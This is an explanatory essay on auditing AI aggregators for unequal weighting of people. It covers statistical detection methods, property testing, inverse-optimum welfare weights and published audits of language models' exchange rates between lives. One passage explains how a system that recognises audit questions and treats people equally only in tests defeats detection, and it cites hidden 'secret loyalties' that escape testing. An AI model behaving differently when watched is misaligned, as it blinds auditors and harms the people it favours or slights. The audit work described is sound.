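So far we have assumed that the auditor tests the right person. If one person among n has extra weight, a random pair includes that person with probability 2/n. With 1,000 people, that is one pair in 500, so an auditor who picks pairs at random needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of including that person. Dividing everyone into 500 separate pairs is better, because it covers each person once and so is certain to include the one with extra weight.

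If the system is consistent, the auditor can do much better by testing groups. The auditor gives each of 1,024 people a different ten-digit binary number and uses each digit to split them into two groups of 512. In each split, one group wants the garden and the other wants the playground, with equal stakes. If a single person has a weight of 1.01, their side wins every time, so each result reveals one digit of that person's number. Repeating each question with the projects swapped rules out a simple bias towards gardens and brings the total to 20 questions.

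This works only if the system adds up 1,024 benefits precisely. If it makes an independent error in each person's benefit, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the group's size. Each split then requires 512 times as many choices as a comparison between two people, so the shortcut no longer saves choices.

An auditor of a noisy system may have to test everyone separately, which raises the problem of multiple comparisons. At the 5% level, 1,000 tests of a perfectly fair system will produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This roughly triples the number of choices each test needs, and even for a million people the factor is only about five.

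Covering everyone adds far more choices to the audit than the correction does. With 1,000 people, a one per cent gap and s = 1, each person has to appear in about 960,000 choices. Since every choice involves two people, the audit needs 480 million choices in total, or 4.8 million at s = 10.

If there are several favourites, the auditor can look for signs of them collectively. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, develop an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results at the 5% level in 250 tests. Chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the share of significant results exceeds the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin's version, called higher criticism, does this at many levels α and takes the largest value of

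√n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

If 20 of 1,000 people have results significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce 10 on average, the value at that level is about 3.2. The method uses the largest of many such values, so its alarm threshold must be higher than a single test's. The auditor can find this threshold by simulating a fair system.

Donoho and Jin calculate how strong the individual signals have to be. They describe each person by a z-score, the number of standard errors by which that person's result exceeds the expected one. Among n people with equal weights, the largest z-score is typically around √(2 log n), which is 5.3 for a million people. A lone favourite has to stand out from this, but a larger number of favourites can be detectable even when none of them does. Applied to a million people, their formulas, which are exact only in the limit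 of large populations, give these values:

| Favourites among a million people | z-score each needs, Bonferroni | z-score each needs, higher criticism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The number of choices needed per person grows with the square of the z-score, so detecting that 500 favourites exist takes about a twentieth as many choices per person as finding one. No method works below the values for higher criticism. When signals are weak, the best place to look is around twice the favourites' average z-score, because although only a small share of the favourites score that high, a much smaller share of everyone else does.

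Higher criticism can show that somebody has extra weight without showing who. Donoho and Jin describe signals that are strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate. An auditor who found such a signal could show that the system is partial but couldn't tell any particular person that it had favoured or wronged them.

The theory starts from independent, normally distributed results. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) reports that higher criticism remains optimal in many other settings, but that it's unclear whether the method can be adapted to tests that each produce several measurements.

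### Testing whether votes count equally

Computer scientists study a related problem called property testing. A tester queries a black box and must usually accept it if it has some property, and usually reject it if it is far from having that property. A voting rule is "ε-far" from having a property if every rule that has the property gives a different result from it on more than a fraction ε of random votes.

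An auditor who knows which way each person voted can easily test for ordinary majority rule by generating random votes and comparing the system's result with the true majority. If the system is ε-far from majority rule, about 3/ε comparisons will reveal a discrepancy with 95% probability, however many voters there are.

The problem is harder if the auditor doesn't know which way each person's input pushes the decision. *Exponentially improved algorithms and lower bounds for testing signed majorities* (Ron and Servedio, 2013) uses "signed majority" for a rule that gives everyone equal weight but may reverse some people's votes. Ron and Servedio interpret these rules as fair voting systems in which each voter leans one of two ways, such as liberal or conservative.

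Matulef, O'Donnell and colleagues (2009), in *Testing ±1-Weight Halfspaces*, had earlier shown that testing for this kind of equality takes more questions than testing whether a rule is a weighted vote of any kind. The number of questions depends on n, the number of voters, and on ε:

| Property to test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary majority rule | About 3/ε |
| A weighted vote with any weights | Depends on ε but not on n |
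| A signed majority, with questions fixed in advance | At least of order n^(1/12); of order √n is enough for fixed ε |
| A signed majority, with questions that depend on earlier answers | At least of order log n; a power of log n is enough for fixed ε |

*New algorithms and lower bounds for monotonicity testing* (2014) reports that the exponent 1/12 comes from Ron and Servedio's proof. In comments on Ron and Servedio's paper, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich points out that signed majorities are harder to test than both ordinary majority rule, which is more specific, and weighted voting, which is more general.

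Matulef and colleagues' algorithm samples a few voters and estimates each one's influence, or Banzhaf voting power. Under majority rule with 10,000 voters, each voter's influence is about 0.8%. Estimating such a small probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 12,500 pairs of elections per voter, and this number grows with √n. Ron and Servedio avoid this growth by repeatedly fixing about half of the votes and checking the rule that remains, choosing each step based on earlier answers.

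Matulef and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow with n by comparing a rule with equal weights to one in which about half the voters have √3 times the weight of the others. Both rules assign each voter's direction at random. The rules disagree on a fixed fraction of all votes, yet fewer than about (log n)/26 questions fixed in advance can't reliably distinguish them. This limit is mainly of theoretical interest, because for a million voters it is less than one question. Even a limit of n^(1/12) would be only about 3.

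The definition of "far" is a bigger problem for detecting small partiality. In an electorate of 1,000 people who vote at random, ties occur 2.5% of the time. If the garden normally wins ties, giving Ana's vote a weight of 1.01 changes the outcome of half the ties, so the weighted rule disagrees with majority rule about 1.3% of the time. A tester with ε set at 2% doesn't have to reject the weighted rule, even though it gives Ana about twice anyone else's voting power.

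Many auditors have only a record of past decisions, and may first want to know whether any set of weights could reproduce it. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (Harms, 2018) shows that if the cases are spread evenly in every direction, about √n random decisions are enough to test this, compared with about n to learn the weights. However, the number needed for the test also includes a factor of ε^(−7), which is ten million when ε is 0.1.

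Real systems will probably never match a weighted vote exactly, so it is more useful to measure how closely one fits. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2026) explains that about d/ε² decisions are enough to measure the distance to the nearest weighted rule with d inputs to within an error of ε, without any assumption about how cases are distributed. For ten people and an error of one percentage point, that is on the order of 100,000 decisions. Finding the best-fitting weights may be harder than collecting the data. If a widely used conjecture in computer science is correct, it takes on the order of 10¹² steps for ten people.

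### Reading weights off real decisions

Economists have inferred welfare weights from government decisions for decades. In the inverse-optimum method, they assume that a government has chosen the tax system it considers best, then work out which weights would make that system optimal.

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) applies this to the United States using all income tax returns from 2012. A tax cut worth $1 to people on the lowest incomes costs the government about $1.15, because some of them change how much they earn to receive larger tax credits. A tax cut worth $1 to people on the highest incomes costs about $0.65, because they respond by earning more, and the tax on those extra earnings recovers part of the cost. A government that is content with this system must value a dollar for the poor 1.15/0.65, or about 1.77, times as much as a dollar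 for the rich. At any other ratio, it could do better by moving money from one group to the other.

These weights apply to dollars, not to utility. With logarithmic utility and a tenfold gap in consumption, as in the Negishi example, equal welfare weights would make a poor person's dollar count ten times as much as a rich person's. Under the tax system it counts only 1.77 times as much, which implicitly gives the rich person's utility more than five times the weight of the poor person's. The tax system therefore appears to favour the poor when the weights are on dollars and the rich when they are on utility.

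The results also depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. Hendren's main estimate assumes an elasticity of 0.3 for high earners, meaning that their taxable income rises by 0.3% when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. He also considers elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5. In his formula, the gap between the top weight and 1 is proportional to the elasticity, so these alternatives would give top weights of about 0.88 and 0.42. He cautions that the weights also change with the economy and the tax system.

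*Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) applies the method to four Dutch political parties in the 2002 election, from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. Before each election, Dutch parties send detailed tax and benefit proposals to CPB, the country's economic policy bureau, which calculates their effects. All four parties generally gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the left-wing parties did so more strongly. But every party gave the middle class more weight than the working poor, and the parties' weights differed far less than their rhetoric did.

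The study also found slightly negative weights for the rich. Taken literally, these weights mean the parties would give up revenue to make rich people worse off, since their top tax rates were so high that lowering them would have raised revenue. Zoutman and colleagues offer the more plausible explanation that the parties may not have seen the lost revenue, because CPB's budget figures left out people's responses to taxes. The negative weights disappeared when the researchers assumed responses half as strong, but the extra weight for the middle class remained. The abstract of the published version, in NHH's *New article by Floris Zoutman* (2017), describes the weights of the rich as close to zero.

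An AI system's mistakes about consequences can look like partiality. If the system gives Ben fewer workshop hours because it underestimates how much he benefits from them, an auditor who knows his true benefit will infer that the system gives him a low weight. Changing the weight wouldn't solve the problem, because the error is in the system's predictions.

A policy can also favour a group in practice without giving its members more weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked households by priority. They used experimental data to estimate how much each household would benefit, then found the weights that best explained the ranking. Indigenous households were more likely to receive support, but they also benefited so much more that the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7%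 less weight than other households. An auditor who compared only acceptance rates would have concluded that the programme gave Indigenous households more weight.

The estimates depend on which benefits and characteristics the researchers include. Björkegren and colleagues note that if an official is racially biased but the model leaves out race, the bias may appear as a preference about income. The researchers also need experimental data on households that the programme would reject, to learn how much those households would have gained.

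Inverse methods are probably far too imprecise to detect a small partiality, since a one per cent error in Ana's estimated benefits shifts her inferred weight by about one per cent. They are better suited to finding large differences between groups, which an auditor can then examine with controlled tests.

### Rare conditions and recognised tests

These sample sizes are enough only if the partiality shows up throughout the cases the auditor examines. If the system favours Ana only under a condition that occurs once in a million cases, the auditor needs about three million random cases for a 95% chance of seeing that condition at least once. If the condition is a particular combination of 40 yes-or-no details, there are about a trillion combinations to search. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) notes that when a function rarely returns "yes", finding a single such case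 may take a huge number of black-box questions.

An auditor can still bound how often such a condition matters if the test cases are a random sample of real ones. If none of 100,000 name swaps changes a consistent system's choice, swaps would change fewer than about 0.003% of real decisions. For a system that makes ten million decisions a year, that could still be 300 decisions, possibly the most important ones.

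Systems that recognise a test and behave differently are a more serious problem. Suppose a noisy system identifies 90% of an audit's questions as tests and treats people equally in those. The average effect of Ana's extra weight falls to a tenth of its normal size, so the auditor needs 100 times as many choices to detect it. If the system recognises every test, the auditor can't detect the extra weight with any number of choices.

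Name-swap tests may be particularly easy for an AI to recognise, since the same situation appears twice with the names exchanged. Auditors can make recognition less likely by using real requests and submitting the two versions far apart. They can also swap people's details at random in a live system, but this affects what real people get. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) warns that deliberately hidden loyalties can also escape outside testing. Such loyalties are probably hardest to find when auditors do not know whom to suspect.

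## What have audits of language models' trade-offs found?

Language models' answers to questions about whom to save imply very unequal exchange rates between groups of people, in some cases about ten lives for one. These rates change greatly with the wording of the question and the task it is part of. Both effects are far larger than Ana's one per cent of extra weight in the courtyard.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

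The best-known audit is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). In its main experiments, 23 language models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that name a number and a group, such as saving 500 people of one religion from terminal illness. They got from choices to exchange rates in four steps:

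1. Ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders. A model with no clear preference often gives the same letter whichever option it stands for (GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B"), and averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split.
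2. Fit a utility to each outcome. The Thurstonian model assumes that an outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It has much the same shape as the logistic curve in RLHF.
3. For each group, fit a curve that gives the utility of saving N people as a ln N + b. The researchers dropped groups whose utilities didn't follow such a curve closely.
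4. Find the numbers of people from two groups that have equal utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

Asking about every pair would take many queries, so the procedure concentrates on pairs that have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

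The researchers argue that such results reflect real value systems and not just noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long software logs. But a high correlation across many outcomes is a weak check on any one exchange rate. If the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a free kayak, the gap between the utilities assigned to a Japanese and an American life could double without much effect on the correlation.

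The logarithm in the third step also makes the rates hard to interpret as welfare weights. In a weighted sum, saving ten people counts ten times as much as saving one. On the fitted curve, going from one person to ten adds only as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is

e^((b₁ − b₂)/a),

so it depends on how strongly the model's answers respond to numbers as well as on how much they favour a group. Here are some examples, assuming that the noise in the difference between two utilities has a standard deviation of 1:

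| Response to numbers (a) | Gap between groups (b₁ − b₂) | Chance of picking the favoured group when numbers are equal | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 59% | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 1.01 |

A ten-to-one rate can therefore come from a strong preference for one group, or from a mild preference in a model that gives little weight to how many people it saves. Both models would allocate medicine badly, but for different reasons.

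### What happens to the people not chosen

The original questions didn't spell out what would happen to the people in the other option. A model could take them to be asking which piece of news is more welcome instead of whom to save. A critic who reran the experiment with the released code removed some of this ambiguity by adding to each option that the people in the other one die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

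| | Original wording | Wording that mentions the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Even with the original wording, the rerun gave a ratio of about six to one, compared with about ten to one in the published figures. Changing the wording kept the groups in the same order but changed the sizes of the gaps between them. The two largest gaps shrank by about 70% and 80% on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios.

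A fixed weighted sum would produce the same choices under both wordings if the people not chosen die either way. The change suggests either that GPT-4o's answers don't come from fixed weights on lives or that it took the original question to mean something else.

The critic favoured the second explanation. News of a rescue also carries information about the world. If someone in the United States survives malaria, the surprise is that anyone there had malaria, which may be bad news. In Nigeria, where the disease is common, the recovery is the main news. A preference for the Nigerian story therefore needn't mean valuing Nigerian lives more.

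The audit's first author replied that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so saving someone from one is little evidence of anything else about a country. He added that the rates had hardly changed when the researchers specified that the patients would otherwise die. He agreed that the paper should have made clearer whether choosing one option ruled out the other, but argued that the critic's version described different states of the world, so it could reasonably produce different utilities.

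The first author is probably right that the malaria argument can't explain a ten-to-one gap for terminal illness. But a small clarification removed most of the gap, so his reply doesn't justify its original size. The critic's wording may not be the correct one either. It mentions each number twice, which may have made the model respond more strongly to numbers. That would increase a, which brings every exchange rate closer to one even if the preference between groups stays the same.

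The first author also reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. He gave no figures, and the February 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* has no results with reasoning. If he is right, the published rates describe models' quick answers and matter less where deployers give a model time to reason. Many deployers would do so for a decision about lives, but some urgent medical or military uses might not allow it.

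The finding about GPT-4o's own well-being has a separate problem, because the model may not have taken "you" to refer to itself. In a smaller test by the same critic, the related model GPT-4o-mini valued extra healthy years for "you" more than for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant.

### Two names for the same people

A blogger repeated the method on newer models in late 2025 and again found large gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 treated the other racial groups almost equally but valued white people only a twentieth as much. All the models favoured women over men to some degree, and only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating both races and sexes equally.

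In the categories about immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 put "undocumented immigrants" at the top of the list and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms generally refer to the same people. A welfare weight belongs to a person, so it can't depend on which name someone uses. The method must therefore be measuring, at least partly, how favourable a phrase sounds in the model's training text, which raises a question about all of these numbers.

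An auditor could include several names for each group as a control. If two names for the same people produce a rate of five to one, the same rate between different groups is weak evidence of a preference between those groups.

The effect of names would still matter in a real aggregator. If an AI system ranks families for housing and two caseworkers describe identical families in different terms, one family could gain a large advantage from its caseworker's wording. That would be arbitrary partiality, even though the system has no stable view of either family.

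### The same choice in five kinds of writing

People usually encounter language models while working on a task, not through a questionnaire. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task changes the trade-offs models make. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from Qwen3, Mistral Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video-blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

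The first experiment compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two had more objective answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

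They also used the larger Llama model to check whether any small change to the prompt would have the same effect. Paraphrasing the instructions produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did so in 5%. Context did so in 37% of tests on the same model.

These results complicate an earlier audit by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham, which asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million comparisons of places and concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, broadly the richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues found that Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South on the subjective questions. All five models leaned further north when the question stood alone than they did on average across the contexts, and further south in the video-blog scripts. A question without a task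 therefore has its own slant and is not a neutral baseline. For the larger Llama model, for example, the average southern country ranked 2.7 places below the average northern one in the bare questionnaire but only 0.7 places below in a video blog.

The second experiment followed Mazeika and colleagues' method more closely. It used 50 outcomes, including preventing a death in each of seven world regions, receiving or owing money, saving animals, and nuclear war. The models compared every pair 20 times in each context. Across all 50 outcomes, the rankings changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. For the outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71 across the models, and was 0.42 for Qwen. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked stopping an AI from modifying and copying itself above preventing a death in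 six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video-blog script and for none in the other contexts.

To calculate exchange rates, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. They then measured the shift between contexts by dividing the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest, so a shift of 2 means the largest rate was double the smallest. The table shows this shift for each model and the number of country comparisons in which context made a significant difference.

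| Model | Country comparisons affected by context (of 60) | Median shift in exchange rates | Shift exceeded by one pair of outcomes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 1.69 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 2.15 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 2.33 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 2.49 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 3.68 | 25.4 |

The five medians average 2.47. It would take 91 successive increases of one per cent to change a weight by that much.

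This average covers all pairs of the 50 outcomes, so it doesn't measure how one region's lives trade against another's. The typical shift was smaller, at 1.84, for preventing a death or adding a year of healthy life, measured against receiving a million dollars. The very large shifts in the last column probably arise when the outcome in the denominator has a utility close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. Chance alone also pushes the ratio of the largest of five estimates to the smallest above one. With independent random errors of 10% in each rate, that ratio would typically be about 1.26.

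The paraphrase and temperature checks used only the country rankings. They show that context matters more than incidental changes for those rankings, but not how much of the 2.47 comes from context.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed too. When the researchers made Qwen answer without reasoning, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Reasoning might therefore bring exchange rates closer to one, as the first author of the earlier audit reported, while making them vary more between tasks. But in the country experiment, the larger Llama model showed significant effects of context in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning, compared with 22 with it. This may be partly because its answers agreed more often between the two orders of the options when it didn't reason, which makes differences easier to detect.

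Anthropic has also found that such preferences are unstable. Trhlik and colleagues cite the system card it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic reported there that the model's preferences between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though in a narrow set of scenarios.

An auditor can still compare Ana and Ben by swapping their preferences within one task, but the result may hold only for that task. A model could give Ana a weight of 1.01 when it drafts a news article and 0.99 when it writes a Reddit post, and an auditor who pooled the two tasks would miss both biases.

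### The price of an hour's delay

A different kind of audit asks models to make small everyday decisions for a user. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models whether to accept money in return for a one-hour delay to an appointment. They varied the user's country across 193 countries and the offer from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents, then estimated the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. These are the averages over three wordings of the question:

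| Model | Africa | Europe | Europe ÷ Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 | 2.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | $7.5 | $12.2 | 1.6 |

All five models asked for the most money for European users, and four of the five asked for the least for African users. (Mistral's lowest average was for South America.)

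The exact ratios are less reliable. With one of the three wordings, Mistral gave all 193 countries the maximum of $25, and Claude Haiku did so for most of them, which pulled their ratios towards 1. GLM's African average is almost at the $1 minimum, so its true ratio could be higher than 5.7.

A model can set lower prices for poorer users without giving their welfare less weight. If utility is logarithmic, a payment of a given share of income is worth the same to a rich person and a poor one, so a model that weighted everyone's time equally would set lower prices for people with lower incomes. DeepSeek and GLM seem to do roughly this, since average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in their prices.

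The same prices would become unfair if an AI system used them to decide who should wait. A scheduling agent that minimised total compensation would delay the people whose time was priced lowest. At GLM's average prices, an hour of a European's time would count for as much as nearly six hours of an African's. Negishi weights have the same effect in climate models.

Income doesn't fully explain the differences in price between countries. He and colleagues predicted each country's price from its economic output per person, then checked which prices were higher than predicted. Averaged across the models, this was true of 65% of countries in Oceania, 28% in Asia and 24% in South America. These differences look more arbitrary than the overall gap between rich and poor countries, although some other local circumstance could explain them. He and colleagues don't treat any of their economic measures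 as the correct standard.

### Dividing treasure and handing out work

Two other audits look at how models share resources. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and judged whether their own share was acceptable. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had seen the same divisions. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate, who gets items worth $73. This share is proportional because it is at least a quarter of the total. The division is also envy-free if no other pirate's share would be worth more to this pirate.

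The models strongly preferred envy-free divisions and accepted weaker guarantees less often than people did. Newer and larger models weren't closer to human judgement. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4.

Some questions offered the pirate a swap. Models were far more likely than people to accept swaps that left someone better off and nobody worse off, but they almost never accepted one that helped another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes did. If the models had been maximising a weighted sum, these refusals would mean that they gave the other pirates very little weight. But they were playing one of the pirates, with its own interests, so the refusals are weak evidence of how they would weigh the four pirates if they had to divide the treasure themselves.

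In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models distribute a series of tasks among 12 recipients. The tasks stood for opportunities to work, and the recipients were smaller language models of differing ability with anonymous labels such as "AAA". Giving every task to the best performers would raise the return per unit of cost, while spreading the tasks out would make the distribution more equal.

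Most of the models favoured efficiency, which led to considerable inequality. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, they scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random task assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues also multiplied equality by the return to get an overall score, on which random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models.

Favouring recipients who do the work well is a reasoned inequality, but efficiency can't explain all of the inequality in the models' allocations. The models concentrated the work, but not on the right recipients. The most efficient model achieved a return of 69, while a simple rule that chose among the recipients with the best record so far achieved 122.

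One likely cause is that they could see only the three most recent rounds and so had a poor record of who had performed well. Another possibility is that they kept returning to certain labels. A name-swap test on the labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

These allocations were also easy to influence. Threats and temptations in the prompt made them more equal and less efficient. Limiting the length of the models' answers, which leaves less room for reasoning, made them less equal. That fits the claim that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to one, although dividing tasks more equally among anonymous recipients differs from weighting lives equally.

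### Group labels and individual weights

The audits of lives and time measure large differences between groups in models' stated choices. A system could give one person slightly more weight without changing any of the audits' results. If Ana and Ben share a nationality, a religion and every other label in the questionnaires, all the exchange rates between groups could equal one while the courtyard system still gave Ana a weight of 1.01. Conversely, a model with a ten-to-one rate between two countries could be perfectly impartial between neighbours, or could be part of a system that uses an explicit formula to give everyone the same weight.

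The difference in scale matters just as much. In the first table's examples with a = 1, an auditor could detect the ten-to-one rate with a handful of questions, but would need about 120,000 independent answers to tell the rate of 1.01 from equal treatment. That is roughly as many answers as Trhlik and colleagues collected from each model for all 50 outcomes. When the rate is that close to equal, a change of wording or task could move it by many times the amount the auditor is trying to measure.

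It also remains uncertain how closely stated choices predict actions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to another format, but the questions were still hypothetical. Trhlik and colleagues mention research that links stated preferences to the advice models give and the requests they refuse, which is a good reason to take large gaps seriously.

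Mazeika and colleagues' proposed remedy is closer to the kind of aggregator that Ana and her neighbours would use. They trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six Americans for each question. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 91% of new questions, up from 73% before training. Every simulated citizen had one vote, but the designers still had to decide how to select the citizens. They drew ages, jobs and incomes from census data, then made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, regardless of the rest of the profile. That choice gives the two parties equal weight and gives no weight to people who belong to neither.

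## How much unequal weight should be tolerated?

A weight of 1.01 that nobody can defend is wrong even though it is close to equal weight. Its seriousness depends on how often it changes the outcome and what people lose when it does.

### An argument in which size plays no part

The case against Ana's extra weight takes four steps:

1. A system that acts for several people should give any two of them the same weight, unless a relevant difference between them justifies something else.
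2. There is no relevant difference between Ana and Ben.
3. Weights of 1.01 and 1 are not the same.
4. So the system should not use them.

The same argument would rule out a weight of 1.000001 or 10. If the weight is arbitrary, the second premise is true by definition, so anyone defending the weight has to dispute the first, which rests on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike.

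The legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out in 1982 that people are alike or unalike only relative to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike for the purpose of hiring at a widget factory, but not for choosing a men's basketball team. The principle that like people should be treated alike therefore forbids very little until somebody specifies the purpose. For example, a rule that always gives Ana a weight of 1.01 is consistent.

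"The Algorithmic Leviathan" (Creel and Hellman, 2022), a paper on automated decisions such as hiring and lending, argues that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. On this view, a lender's purpose is profit, so applicants who call its rule arbitrary are complaining that it pursues its own profit badly, and it doesn't owe them efficiency. The lender does wrong if it breaks a promise about its criteria or acts for a bad reason, such as an applicant's race, but not if its reason is merely silly.

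This defence doesn't apply well to an aggregator. The courtyard system exists to serve the three neighbours, and for that purpose Ana and Ben are alike. Favouring Ana fails Ben, even if it raises the operator's profits. Operators will also often have told people that everyone counts equally, so giving Ana extra weight would break a promise. The first premise is therefore plausible for a system that acts on people's behalf, but much weaker for one that chooses among them for somebody else's benefit.

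### Too small to matter?

A small extra weight doesn't always cause a small harm. In the near-tie, one per cent extra for Ana left Ben worse off by more than half the distance between his best and worst options. So even if a harm too small to notice can't be a serious wrong, it doesn't follow that every small extra weight should be tolerated.

The reply works better when the system divides something smoothly. In the workshop example, Ana's weight of 1.01 costs Ben about half an hour a month out of 50 hours, which he would probably never notice. If the same system manages ten thousand workshops, it moves about 5,000 hours a month from people like Ben to people like Ana. Someone who adds up losses across people will find this serious, while someone who counts only individual complaints will answer that nobody can complain of losing more than half an hour a month.

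A more technical version of the reply appeals to measurement error. If an AI system knows people's utilities only to within five per cent, one per cent extra weight might seem as good as zero. In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from New Jersey about the sizes of its congressional districts. The largest and smallest districts differed by about 0.7%, while the census probably missed more than one per cent of the population, so the state concluded that the difference was "the functional equivalent of zero".

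The judges answered with an example in which the census counts 502,500 people in one district and 497,500 in another, a difference of one per cent, and misses one per cent of the state's population. If it misses people evenly, the real difference is still one per cent. The districts are equal only if three-quarters of the missing people live in the one with the lower count, and the difference nearly doubles if three-quarters live in the one with the higher count. Without evidence about where the missing people live, the district with the higher count is still more likely to be the larger.

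The same reasoning applies to weights. Errors in the neighbours' utilities will sometimes hurt Ana and sometimes help her, but they offset her extra weight only when they happen to hurt her. They also make the extra weight harder for an auditor to prove, but they don't make it any fairer.

### One system, many decisions

The conclusion of the 2022 argument about hiring and lending changes when one system replaces many managers with different quirks. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screener. If such a screener misjudges an applicant, one employer after another may reject them.

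On this view, the wrong lies in shutting someone out of a large part of working or financial life. Arbitrariness matters indirectly, because a harm that large needs a justification and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a sound business reason might not be enough to justify it. Competition between developers may not prevent such exclusion, since systems that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Medical AI developers in the United States, for example, have drawn their patient data mostly from California, Massachusetts and New York.

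Giving someone one per cent less weight can exclude them entirely when the competitors are closely matched. Suppose ten applicants for a job have scores between 100 and 100.5, and the system arbitrarily reduces one applicant's score by one per cent. That applicant then scores at most 99.5 and comes last. If every employer uses the system and every field is this close, the applicant gets none of the jobs they apply for, instead of about one in ten.

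The proposed remedy is for a company to choose a model at random for each decision, so that the same people aren't wrongly rejected every time. This can work because several models are often equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, random choice gives both a chance of being accepted.

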